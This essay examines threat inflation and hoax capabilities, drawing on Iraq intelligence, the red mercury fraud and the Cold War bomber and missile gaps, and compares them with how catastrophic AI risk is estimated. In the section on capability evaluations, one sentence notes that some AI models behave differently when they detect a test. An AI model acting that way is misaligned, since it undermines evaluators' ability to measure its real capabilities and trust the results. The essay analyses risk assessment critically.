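# How hoax capabilities and threat inflation distort assessments of catastrophic AI risk

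## What threat inflation is and how a threat estimate is made

Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. Political scientists use the term mostly for foreign policy. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) traces its popular use to the "war on terror" and the American campaign for war against Iraq. Nobody found Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion. The practice predates the term, since American officials in the 1950s credited the Soviet Union with bombers and missiles it did not have. Smugglers have also for decades offered "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist.

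Governments and companies now make similar estimates about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether a rival country is about to pull ahead, whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Some of these dangers may well be real, and overlooking a real one can do more harm than a false alarm. The weapons cases are useful because historians now know roughly what the opponent had, and can compare it with what officials claimed and the evidence those officials had.

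### Four things that look alike afterwards

Thrall and Cramer begin by defining threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They add that many scholars, including some of their own contributors, find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that it depends on motive, which is hard to establish even after the archives open. A definition based on evidence avoids this problem. Under that definition, an analyst who calls a weapon's existence "certain" when the only evidence is one doubtful witness inflates the threat, even if the analyst sincerely believes the weapon exists.

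Belief in a nonexistent threat can have several origins. A *hoax capability* is a nonexistent weapon or ability that someone presents as real for their own gain, which may be money, asylum or a war against an enemy. The supposed owner may know nothing about it. A *bluff* is a false or ambiguous claim that an opposing state or group makes about what it can do, usually to deter or impress.

An honest overestimate occurs when assessors read thin evidence in good faith and still rate a threat too high. It often comes from a *worst-case estimate*, which describes the most an opponent could have but which readers often take for what it probably has. Military planners have good reason to ask for such estimates, but the figures mislead when they lose the worst-case label. According to a press account archived by Global Policy Forum, Lord Butler's official 2004 review of Britain's Iraq intelligence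 found that assessors had over-reacted to earlier errors, so that worst-case estimates without their caveats could become the accepted view.

The remaining possibility is deliberate exaggeration, where an assessor or an advocate knows that the evidence is weaker than the claim. In practice, these origins can combine, as when an analyst believes an exile's hoax and passes it to a minister who knowingly leaves out the doubts. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. Checking a source's background may expose a hoax but does little about a worst-case figure that a reader has misunderstood.

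### Why a wrong estimate is not proof of inflation

An analyst who gives a rival an 80 per cent chance of having a weapon should be wrong in one such case out of five. Wolf applied this reasoning to Iraq in *Looking Backward and Forward*. He argued that a failure to find weapons would not show that the earlier estimate was wrong, since Iraq might also have destroyed them or moved them abroad, or the agents might have decomposed. The point about probability is sound, but the other explanations could be used to defend almost any estimate. Wolf himself went on to ask how to hold estimators accountable.

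The same caution applies to people who call a danger overblown because it passed, since surviving a risk does not show that the risk was small. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, a deliberately sceptical guide for military officers, argues that the alarm over the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was misplaced. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Soviet Union then had 3,322 nuclear warheads, and Stigler reasons partly from the fact that the United States later lived with a Soviet arsenal of about 45,000, its size by 1986. His stronger argument is that the missiles bound for Cuba amounted to a fraction of NATO's striking power in 1962, because Kennedy's advisers could have made that comparison themselves.

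So the test is whether the claim went beyond the evidence available when it was made. An estimate that fails this test may still turn out right by luck, and one that passes may turn out wrong. Realist scholars, who explain what states do by their insecurity, doubt that anyone can apply the test. As Thrall and Cramer describe the realist view, leaders cannot know an opponent's intentions and must attend to the worst case, and afterwards it is usually impossible to say which interpretations were implausible at the time.

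Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives a partial answer. He lists four signs that separate inflation from ordinary caution:

- claims outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case assertions on many questions that have little to do with each other;
- a double standard for evidence, strict with reassuring reports and lenient with alarming ones;
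- circular reasoning.

The realists' objection does apply to the expert range, since someone has to choose the experts. It is much weaker against the other signs, which a reader can check without knowing the truth about the weapons. For example, if an unbiased analyst had to pick a side on five unrelated questions, each evenly balanced on the evidence, the chance of choosing the alarming answer all five times would be one in 32. An estimate that assumes the worst on every such question therefore deserves suspicion even before anyone has inspected a site.

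An exchange between Robert Jervis and Thomas Powers in the *New York Review of Books* shows how the evidence test works in a disputed case. Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the Iraq intelligence failure, wrote that he would have liked to blame President Bush and Vice President Cheney for it, but that his research did not support this. Powers replied that the evidence for an active nuclear programme had been sparse, fragmentary and inconclusive. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book, reports his view that the intelligence agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein was more plausible than the alternatives, and locates the real failure in the certainty of the judgement, which the CIA's director called a "slam dunk". The two positions are closer than they seem, because a reading can be the most plausible one available and still have little evidence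 behind it. By the evidence test, the agencies inflated the threat by being too certain of their reading, whether or not the reading itself was reasonable.

### From capability, intent and vulnerability to a policy

A threat estimate combines what an opponent can do, what it wants to do, and how exposed the target is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets this out in a formula common in American security agencies:

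Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence means the harm that follows. Risk is the product of the three, so a small value for any one of them keeps the risk small. The Federation gives the example of polio, where vaccination made people far less vulnerable and the risk fell sharply, although the virus survived.

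Intent is the hardest term to observe. Stigler recounts that the Lebanese group Hizballah fired 246 rockets into Israel on the day before the 2006 ceasefire, its highest daily total of the war. It stopped when Israel did and largely held back for the following decade. Anyone counting only rockets would not have expected that restraint. But the group began firing again in October 2023. Planners dislike estimates that rely on an opponent's restraint because intent can change faster than an arsenal.

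The Federation warns that the formula is a heuristic. Opponents adapt to defences, and the terms influence one another. An assessor's judgement of one term can also bias their judgement of another. Kaufmann describes circular reasoning by the Bush administration, which treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility. In the formula, such reasoning lets one suspicion raise two factors, so their product increases without any new evidence.

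An estimate passes through four stages, and a false capability can get in at any of them.

*Collection* brings in agents' reports, intercepted messages, photographs and defectors' stories. Hoaxes and bluffs usually enter at this stage, and more easily when good sources are few. According to Global Policy Forum's account, Butler's review said that the scarcity of sources and the urgency might have led British intelligence to trust untried agents more than normal, and that officers had asked reliable agents about matters far outside what they usually reported on.

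*Analysis* turns the reports into a judgement. According to the same account, the British assessment staff did not fully know key informants' access and background, so they could not judge why those people were talking. Analysts also fill gaps between reports with assumptions. A later paper may cite an earlier judgement as settled and leave out the doubts that came with it.

At *publication*, the judgement is shortened for ministers, parliaments and newspapers, and the qualifications are the easiest part to cut. Butler concluded in his review, PBS (2004) reported, that the British government's public dossier of September 2002 may have left readers believing in "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, made a harsher charge against American officials, saying they misrepresented the threat by dropping caveats and probabilities from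 their public statements. A published estimate can mislead even if nobody lies, however, and the Acronym Institute's summary of the Butler review records that he found no deliberate distortion by politicians.

*Policy* is the last stage, but it also affects the earlier ones. Leaders choose which judgements to repeat, and repetition can make a claim seem more certain. Stigler describes how the Bush administration suggested that Iraq might be pursuing a weapons programme, and how by the time of the invasion most Americans believed that Iraq already had the weapons. Officials who have settled on a threat also tend to ask collectors for more about it, which rewards the next person who offers a story about it.

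### How people estimate catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or injures people on a mass scale, or does comparable damage to the systems a society depends on. Human extinction is the most extreme case, but the lower limit varies considerably between definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term "severe harm" for incidents serious enough to harm humanity significantly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Extinction would involve over a hundred million times as many victims as that threshold of 50, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little unless its author specifies which kind.

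Estimates usually begin with a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. For misuse, Shah and colleagues ask who the attacker might be, what the AI system can do and what the attacker would do with it. They treat misalignment separately, as cases where the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The threat model shows which abilities the harm would require.

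A *capability evaluation* then tests what a model can do, usually on tasks linked to a possible harm. DeepMind defines a capability threshold at which misuse could occur and ties it to a measurable score. If the model falls short, the developer argues that it lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards; if it reaches the threshold, the developer adds them. The test is designed to rule out a harm when the score is low. A high score does not show that the harm is likely, because the harm would also require an attacker, a motive and many practical steps. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had, try to provide some of the missing evidence.

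Test scores can overstate or understate the danger a model poses. The Federation of American Scientists points out that answering virology questions well does not necessarily show that a model can help someone carry out harmful biological work. A poor score can hide dangers that appear only when a motivated person connects the model to other tools, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

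No test can answer questions such as whether AI will kill most people this century, so researchers ask specialists or practised forecasters for a probability. Forecasters have little direct evidence, so they rely on thought experiments, extrapolation and analogies. Their forecasts depend heavily on which analogy they choose. Someone who compares AI with cryptocurrency will expect a different future from someone who compares it with electricity or an alien species. Nobody can check a single probability against an event that happens once or never, so the best available check is the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner.

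Developers and lawmakers act on these estimates through thresholds. DeepMind forecasts when a model will reach a capability threshold so that staff can prepare safeguards in time. California's act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do.

Shah and colleagues say they prepare for risks "even before they start to appear likely". This precaution is not threat inflation, because they state the uncertainty along with the risk. It becomes inflation when a reader assumes that a company expects the harms it prepares for, just as people have long mistaken worst-case estimates for forecasts.

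### Where AI resembles the weapons cases and where it does not

Secrecy is common to both. A developer can use a model internally for months before outsiders see it, and it rarely publishes the training data or full test results. Few people have the access and skill to check a claim about such a model, and those who do often work for the company that made it. Sources with a stake in the findings are also common. Google DeepMind develops the models whose dangers its staff assess. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, paid for the Federation's report. Neither fact makes the work wrong, but an intelligence officer would want both recorded. The Federation urges governments to build the capacity to judge AI claims without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

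*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works stress considerable differences between the two technologies: AI is software, it changes very fast, private firms lead its development whereas states led early nuclear work, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The first difference matters most for threat estimates, because satellite photographs of missile sites closed the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what the models inside can do. Hatz argues that a cautionary lesson does not require the two technologies to be closely similar. This is true of lessons about errors in handling evidence, which depend more on sources and institutions than on physics. It would not justify applying a historical frequency, such as how often weapons scares proved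 false, to AI.

Anyone with an account can try a released AI model, repeat a company's demonstration and publish the failures. This gives AI assessors a large advantage over American analysts, who could not test Soviet missiles themselves, and it means that a hoax about a public model should be exposed quickly. Assessors cannot run such tests on models that a developer keeps to itself or on a rival state's secret programme, so there they must rely on spies, leaks and company statements.

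A bomber fleet takes years to build, so an estimate of it stays roughly valid while analysts argue. AI abilities change within months, and the Federation notes that the frontier may already have moved by the time an evaluation yields strong evidence. A claim that was inflated in January can be accurate by autumn, and its author will then seem to have been right all along. Judging an AI claim fairly therefore requires knowing when it was made, which model it concerned and what evidence existed at the time.

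## How red mercury, a weapon material that did not exist, kept its buyers

Red mercury is a supposed Soviet nuclear material that smugglers and swindlers have offered for sale for more than forty years. In the most alarming accounts, a small quantity would set off a nuclear explosion without uranium or plutonium, the hardest materials for a would-be bomb maker to get. Nobody has produced a sample that does this. Red mercury is a nearly pure example of a hoax capability, because sellers profited from belief in it while the state that had supposedly invented it denied making it.

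### From a rumour to an export boom

The rumour predates the boom. Grant, Moody and colleagues (1998) date the hoax to 1979 in *Nuclear forensics in law enforcement applications*. They tested suspicious samples for criminal investigators at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The Sunday Times' *Red Mercury* (1992) quotes a US Department of Energy scientist who remembered hearing of lost bottles of red mercury nearly twenty years earlier.

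Large-scale sales of red mercury began as the Soviet Union collapsed. Food was short in 1991, and the government let firms and cities export raw materials to pay for imports. Dobrynin and Coalson (2022), in *Vladimir Putin, Red Mercury, And 'The Last Great Swindle'*, describe dozens of would-be exporters who asked for permission to sell red mercury and promised rich foreign customers. One of them, Oleg Sadykov, persuaded President Boris Yeltsin to sign a secret decree in February 1992 that let Sadykov's company, Promekologia, produce and export up to ten tonnes a year. Another firm, Alkor, partnered with a St Petersburg city committee chaired by Vladimir Putin.

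Sellers usually asked $100,000 to $300,000 a kilogram, according to a 1997 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quoted in *The Curious Case of Red Mercury* (Camp, 2013). Sadykov had a contract with a Californian company for 84 tons at $24 billion, or about $286,000 a kilogram. *Doomsday gel, fact or fake?* (Higgins, 1994) traced the company's headquarters to a garage. The man who had signed the company's letter of recommendation said he had been tricked.

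Governments rejected the claim early. Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, examined the properties sellers described and concluded that red mercury did not exist. The Department of Energy gave the same warning in February 1992. That October a Russian commission under Vice-President Aleksandr Rutskoi agreed, and ordered all agencies to stop considering requests to export it. The commission thought some dealers might have used the name as a cover for shipping platinum, uranium or plutonium abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, saw no nuclear use for the substance in 1992, and its spokesman called the whole thing "a bunch of malarkey" in 2004.

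Offers of red mercury continued anyway. In September 2004 London police arrested three men over an alleged plot to buy it, and a jury acquitted them in 2006. In June 2015 a purchasing agent for Islamic State sent photographs of a supposed red mercury warhead to C. J. Chivers, a *New York Times* reporter. In Public Radio Tulsa's interview *ISIS Is Trying To Create A Doomsday Bomb* (2015), Chivers said the agent expected such a weapon to break the front lines in Iraq and Syria. In March 2019 police in Kyiv arrested four men for allegedly trying to sell two litres of red mercury for nearly €250,000. During the coronavirus pandemic VICE found online dealers offering it as a cure, one at $2,500 a kilogram and another at £25,000 a gram. One TikTok video about red mercury has drawn 6.1 million views, according to the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts.

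### A claim that changed to suit the buyer

Sellers never agreed on what red mercury was. Dobrynin and Coalson found it described as a powder, a liquid and a gas, and the only constants were its reddish colour and enormous price. Camp sorts its supposed uses by customer. Buyers without uranium or plutonium were told it could make a bomb that needed neither, those without centrifuges that it helped to enrich uranium, and owners of old Scud missiles that it would guide the missiles to their targets. In *Red Mercury*, a Moscow Times article from the early 1990s, a London metals trader said it seemed to be a "full-service commodity".

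This made the claim very hard to refute, because a test can only count against a definite statement. Each laboratory result ruled out only one version of the claim. If a sample did not explode, it might still be a coating for stealth aircraft. If a bottle held plain mercury, believers could say that it was a fake and that the real substance was somewhere else. The American physicist Samuel Cohen, who believed in red mercury, wrote in 2003 that sellers had sometimes passed fake versions to gullible buyers. On that account, no number of failed analyses could disprove the theory. A careful buyer would have made the seller write down, before any test, what the material did and which result would prove the seller wrong.

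Claims about a single firm's product, Alkor's red mercury, changed within a year. In November 1991 a trade official tried to get Alkor a licence to sell 400 kilograms to Hungary for $30 million. He attached an analysis by chemists at the Academy of Sciences, who had identified the product as mercury pyroantimonate, an ordinary industrial compound with no military application. He could therefore argue that it was harmless and needed no special licence. Yet the Hungarian price was $75,000 a kilogram, about 25 times the price Dobrynin and Coalson give for the compound. By October 1992 Alkor's scientific director was telling the Sunday Times that the product could be used to make a nuclear weapon.

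A red compound of mercury and antimony does exist, but nobody has found one with the powers that sellers described. The compound's existence helped the sellers, because a chemist could honestly certify its formula.

Sellers also controlled the conditions of testing. Many of the offers that reached London metal traders required the buyer to inspect, test and pay within three days. The Moscow Times reported that traders and intelligence analysts suspected someone had mildly irradiated the material to mislead buyers about its use in weapons. An Italian physicist who had analysed a seized sample put the half-life of such a mixture at about 80 hours. After a month only about 1/500 of its radioactivity would remain, so a believer could blame a later negative result on the delay. By 1994 Sadykov was declining to provide samples, and he told Higgins that people who wanted to see red mercury could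 buy it.

### Secrecy, price and expert believers

States use code names to conceal real nuclear materials, so the absence of red mercury from open scientific literature proved little. In the BBC's 2019 article *'Red mercury'*, Mark Hibbs recalls investigating the rumours as a journalist in the late 1980s, when outsiders did not know whether Soviet nuclear stocks would stay secure. Russian scientists told him that "red mercury" was a nickname for a known nuclear isotope. Neither Moscow nor Washington would confirm or deny it. Camp identifies the material as lithium deuteride, the fuel of modern thermonuclear weapons. If that is right, a seller could have found weapons scientists who recognised the name.

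Official denials had little effect on believers. When Russian ministries insisted that red mercury did not exist, its promoters replied that officials were hiding it even from Yeltsin. Two decades later, Chivers met people who took any Western denial as proof that it was real. This fits Kaufmann's sign of circular reasoning. A denial is evidence of a secret only if officials are more likely to issue one when there is a secret, and here they would have denied that red mercury existed whether or not it did.

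People also took red mercury's high price and active trade as evidence that it was real. Alkor's scientific director said prices were so high because of the material's nuclear use, and the Sunday Times found the flourishing black market "baffling" if the material was a hoax. German police had details of 100 deals or attempted deals in the first half of 1992, although the official German view was that red mercury was a fraud. But an asking price shows only what a seller hopes to get, and a sale shows only that the buyer believed the story. Some sellers also used containers with radiation symbols to make the story more convincing.

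Several people with credentials came to believe, or half believe, in red mercury. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Aldermaston, Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, told Higgins that he had been a sceptic until he visited Russia for a television documentary. He argued that even if 95 reports in 100 were fraudulent, some were not. That does not follow, because the remaining five may be reports that nobody has checked. Vic Hogsett, an analyst at Los Alamos, said that every story came to nothing once someone investigated it. Barnaby also thought that only an enormous conspiracy could explain so many false witnesses, but people can sincerely repeat a false rumour without conspiring.

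The Sunday Times quoted two more experts who had become less sceptical. John Large, a nuclear adviser to Greenpeace, had travelled to Yekaterinburg with one of the newspaper's reporters. John Hassard, a physicist at Imperial College London, wanted an official inquiry into the newspaper's findings. Neither gave the story independent support, since both were reacting at least partly to the newspaper's investigation.

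Cohen's name carried the most weight, because he was known as the father of the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills more by radiation than by blast. A thermonuclear weapon fuses light atoms, which takes enormous heat and pressure to start. In known designs, these come from a fission explosion, which splits uranium or plutonium atoms. Cohen claimed that red mercury was a "ballotechnic" material, one that reacts violently without exploding in the usual sense, and that it could compress the fusion fuel directly. The resulting pure-fusion bomb would need no uranium or plutonium, so it would escape controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, which work largely by tracking those materials.

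The main objection is that chemical reactions release far less energy than nuclear ones. A chemical reaction rearranges the electrons around atoms and releases a few electronvolts per atom, while splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. Weight for weight, fission yields millions of times as much energy as high explosive, and no unusual reaction in a compound of mercury, antimony and oxygen could close that gap. Some promoters also claimed that intense radiation had transformed the compound, which would mean the limits of ordinary chemistry did not apply. But a material that had stored nuclear energy in this way should be radioactive, which a laboratory can check with a few grams.

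### What the samples contained

Grant and colleagues made this check at Livermore. Investigators sent them two specimens, of 3.6 and 4.9 grams, in plastic needle holders wrapped in aluminium foil. X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements by the X-rays they give off, showed mercury with small amounts of cadmium, silver and zinc, matching a sample of very pure ordinary mercury. The chemists then counted gamma rays overnight and detected nothing above the normal background. In their most sensitive test, they used chemical separation to look for radium, thorium, uranium and plutonium, and found no sign of them. All the supposed red mercury that the laboratory had examined by 1998 was consistent with plain mercury, mercury oxide or mercury iodide.

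Other laboratories found much the same. Sadykov delivered five kilograms to Russian customs in December 1992, and analysts identified it as metallic mercury mixed with mercury oxide, which gave it a brick-red colour. Scientists at the Academy of Sciences in Moscow kept a collection of fakes that included mercury tinged with brick dust and an empty bottle painted with nail polish. In 2011 American specialists in Afghanistan examined two canisters that European special forces had obtained. According to Skeptoid, a podcast on popular myths, one held ordinary mercury and the other was empty.

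One seizure is an exception because it contained real weapon material. In May 1994, German police searching a home in Tengen on an unrelated matter found a lead container holding plutonium, mercury, aluminium, silicon, zirconium, broken glass and brush bristles. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of smuggling from the former Soviet Union, gives the amount as 6.15 grams of plutonium-239, far too little for a bomb. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* suggests, because of the mercury, that someone may have used the mixture in a red mercury scam. Nobody has established where the plutonium came from.

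The Moscow collection also contained reactor fuel and low-grade uranium. A police force that ignored every tip about red mercury because it did not exist would sometimes have missed radioactive material, and analysing each sample was a small burden by comparison.

### Police, reporters and dealers confirm one another

Much of the demand for smuggled nuclear material came from people investigating the smuggling. Potter and Sokova found that the buyers in most of the significant cases from 1992 to 1995, which involved real uranium or plutonium, were undercover police or intelligence agents. *The Great Mercury Plot!*, a blog post about the London arrests, quotes the *Bulletin* as reporting in 1997 that authorities in Russia and Central Europe could hardly identify a buyer who was not an officer, an agent or a journalist. Yet each arrest looked like evidence of a trade to people who read about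 it.

The London case began with an informant, known in court as Mr B, who failed to interest the police and went instead to Mazher Mahmood, an undercover reporter for the tabloid *News of the World*. Mahmood posed as a possible source of red mercury and recorded his meetings with the suspects. The Register's *Amazing terror weapons* (2006) points out that the anti-terrorist police became interested only once Mahmood was involved. The *News of the World* then announced that it had foiled a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material.

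At the trial the prosecutor told the jury it was "irrelevant" whether red mercury existed. The Register conceded that this was correct for the charges, which depended on what the men believed and intended. But it did not settle whether the police themselves had believed in red mercury. LCCSA's *Three cleared of plotting dirty bomb* (2006), a press report reproduced by a London solicitors' association, gives the defendants' accounts. One said he thought he was buying a chemical for cleaning banknotes, another that he wanted to clear his debts, and the third that he had planned to tip off a police contact. The jury acquitted all three. They had spent almost two years in jail, and the trial had cost close to £1 million.

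Press coverage also produced new customers. In *The Deadly Grapefruit Bomb*, a *Daily Mirror* article about a television programme he had helped make, Hounam (1993) reported that Russian scientists had invented an atomic device the size of a grapefruit. Twenty years later, a Turkish news report described the arrest of three men with a "red mercury rocket warhead". According to Skeptoid, that report inspired Islamic State's arms buyer to place his order. Chivers said he wrote his article partly to mock journalists who type up whatever they hear. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he had turned down outlandish stories he could not confirm, and later read them under another reporter's name.

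### Whether an intelligence service planted the story

Many people who study the trade suspect a deception. Camp reports a common belief that the KGB (the Soviet security service) or its successor planted newspaper articles to see who wanted a cheap bomb. In other versions, the Americans were also involved. Chivers found that the idea was common among Western non-proliferation officials, who admitted when he asked that they had no evidence. The BBC found no proof of American involvement either.

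The motive is plausible, since such a trap would cost little and waste dangerous people's time, but the dates fit the theory badly. Camp's main example, a 1993 *Pravda* article, appeared after the American warning and the Russian commission, so it cannot have created the market. Meanwhile, the KGB and other Soviet and Russian agencies were telling their own government that nobody had made red mercury. A security service could have lied to its ministers, but if the theory allows for that, a denial supports it as much as an admission would.

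Ordinary fraud explains the boom, even if nobody planned it. An export licence was valuable in itself, and the commission suspected that licence holders used it to export other goods. Dobrynin and Coalson describe another trick, in which the foreign customer made a down payment in hard currency but the contract set the penalty for non-delivery in roubles, which were rapidly losing value. The weaker claim that authorities used the story once it was circulating has better support, because the police in London plainly did so.

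### The harm, and the missing estimate

The hoax did the most harm to people who had no interest in nuclear weapons. In parts of southern Africa, people came to believe that landmines and mortar bombs contain small amounts of red mercury, and some have died breaking them open to get it. Press reports blamed such an attempt for an explosion that killed five people in Chitungwiza, Zimbabwe, in January 2013. Camp mentions reports that arms dealers started the rumour to sell surplus stock. The Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *Campaign Against Red Mercury* (2015) features Michael Moore, who set up a website to warn people that the substance does not exist.

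No public record shows that any government raised its estimate of another country's or group's weapons because of red mercury. American, British and German officials treated it as a fraud or doubted it. Other mistakes over red mercury are on record. Yeltsin signed a decree, Czechoslovak agents tore apart an airport in 1991 looking for 60 kilograms that were not there, and an Italian judge became convinced that Libya, Iraq and Iran were buying regular quantities. A secret assessment may have raised an estimate, but nobody has produced one. It could have happened, since press errors do reach government documents. Potter and Sokova give the example of a 2002 report by the US National Intelligence Council, which listed as an alleged theft of nuclear material what was at most a failed attempt.

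Interest in red mercury gave governments evidence of a buyer's intent. United Nations inspectors found boxes of paperwork on the substance in a Baghdad building in 1992, and Islamic State's search for it suggested that the group would have used such a weapon if it could. Governments could learn nothing about a buyer's capability from this interest, except perhaps that the buyer had not found a better route to a bomb.

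The case explains how a market in false claims keeps going, but not how a national estimate fails, because governments had weapons designers who could judge the physics and laboratories that could test samples. The forged documents on Niger uranium got much further into official claims about Iraq. An unverifiable report of a secret Chinese AI project gives laboratories no sample to test.

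## How the bomber gap and the missile gap arose and were closed

Between 1955 and 1961 American intelligence agencies twice greatly overestimated the Soviet forces that could strike the United States. The first overestimate, of long-range bombers, became known as the bomber gap. The second, the missile gap, was of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets able to carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to North America. Unlike red mercury, both weapons existed. The agencies were wrong about how many the Soviet Union had and how fast it was building more, and no laboratory test could correct those errors.

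US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). For most of the 1950s the Air Force supplied the figures on Soviet bombers and missiles, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no charter for military analysis. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, uses declassified files to recount this history and reprints two earlier studies: an internal history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

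### From 28 aircraft to a fleet of hundreds

In April 1954 American air attachés watched a rehearsal for Moscow's May Day air show and saw between 12 and 20 new jet bombers of a type the Americans called the Bison. Air Force analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had probably built 25 to 40. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955 the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and concluded that the factory was building them much faster than they had thought.

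Some histories state as fact that the same aircraft circled round and flew past again, but Kaplan treats this as later, unconfirmed speculation. Either way, the display caused only a small part of the error, because most of the forecast came from a calculation about the factory.

All Bisons came from the Fili plant in Moscow. Analysts worked out its floor space from German Second World War reconnaissance photographs, and attachés reported any extensions. The analysts inferred from the floor space how many aircraft an efficient manufacturer could build there. They added a "learning curve", a rule from American aircraft companies for how output rises with experience, and assumed the plant ran two shifts. They also assumed a second plant would open once the first reached its peak. These steps gave a projection of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions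 and Capabilities* puts the projections made from 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800 heavy bombers.

Each step described what the Soviet Union could build if it wanted to. The analysts had no evidence that anyone in Moscow had ordered a second plant or a second shift. The forecast for tanker aircraft, which refuel bombers in the air, had even less basis. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 Soviet tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling. It eventually acquired about 70.

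A CIA office that studied the Soviet economy corrected the bomber estimate. Its head, Edward Proctor, had won access to the bomber data because his staff had to estimate Soviet military spending. They knew how to read factory markings, and they noticed that the tail numbers of the Bisons in the attachés' photographs ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. The Air Force believed that the plant built bombers in batches of ten, but the gaps suggested batches of five, which would mean about half the estimated output.

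The Air Force reasonably replied that the sample was too small, but that objection can be tested. If the plant had built complete batches of ten and the photographs had caught aircraft at random, the chance that ten different aircraft would all come from the first half of a batch would have been below one in a thousand. Proctor's staff also had separate evidence from other markings, which showed when each aircraft was made. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the factory would hardly have had time to build six more aircraft between 24 and 31.

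By 1957 Proctor's office was convinced that the NIE was wrong. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, hesitated to overrule the Air Force on aircraft, partly because nobody had an alternative estimate. Photographs of Soviet factories taken by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the country in 1956, then helped resolve the dispute. By 1958 the bomber gap had disappeared from the estimates. The Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150 heavy bombers, plus some 50 converted to tankers.

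### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket, which Western analysts called the SS-6, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These were real achievements, and they changed the estimates at once. From 1954 until March 1957 the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, an estimate Garthoff considers fairly close to the truth. After Sputnik they moved the date to 1958 or 1959.

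Officials had learned a good deal about the rocket but almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union would make. Earlier that year, in the CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957), they had complained of an "almost complete absence of evidence" on Soviet missile production and deployment. They had estimated future programmes only by what seemed feasible and reasonable.

In December the agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), also known as SNIE 11-10-57. They defined a first operational capability as ten missiles and a "substantial" one as 500, and wrote that both definitions were arbitrary. They judged that the Soviet Union could probably reach 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or at most three years. A briefing note, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, put the date for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.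 The Soviet Union had four missiles in mid-1961, when the estimate, by Garthoff's reading, allowed for up to 500.

Kaplan traces the number to American studies of possible targets, which had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers for a successful attack. When the bombers failed to appear, he writes, Air Force Intelligence in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure. The December estimate neither confirms nor contradicts this, since it calls 500 arbitrary without explaining why that number was chosen. Kaplan's account explains why the failure of the bomber forecast did so little to weaken the missile forecast, because analysts could conclude that they had been wrong only about the type of weapon and not about the size of the Soviet threat.

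Over the next four years the agencies increasingly disagreed. The table compares their main forecasts with what the Soviet Union fielded, using figures from Garthoff and from Parkinson and Potter. From 1960 the estimators counted missiles on launchers, because a missile in a warehouse could not take part in a first attack.

| Forecast | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
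| Heavy bombers, forecast 1955–57 | 700–800 | source of the joint figure | no separate figure | about 150, plus some 50 tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, forecast December 1957 | up to 500 | no separate figure | no separate figure | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, forecast August 1960 | between the other two | about 200 | about 50 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1963, forecast August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| ICBMs in mid-1961, estimated June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
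| ICBMs by mid-1963, forecast June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |

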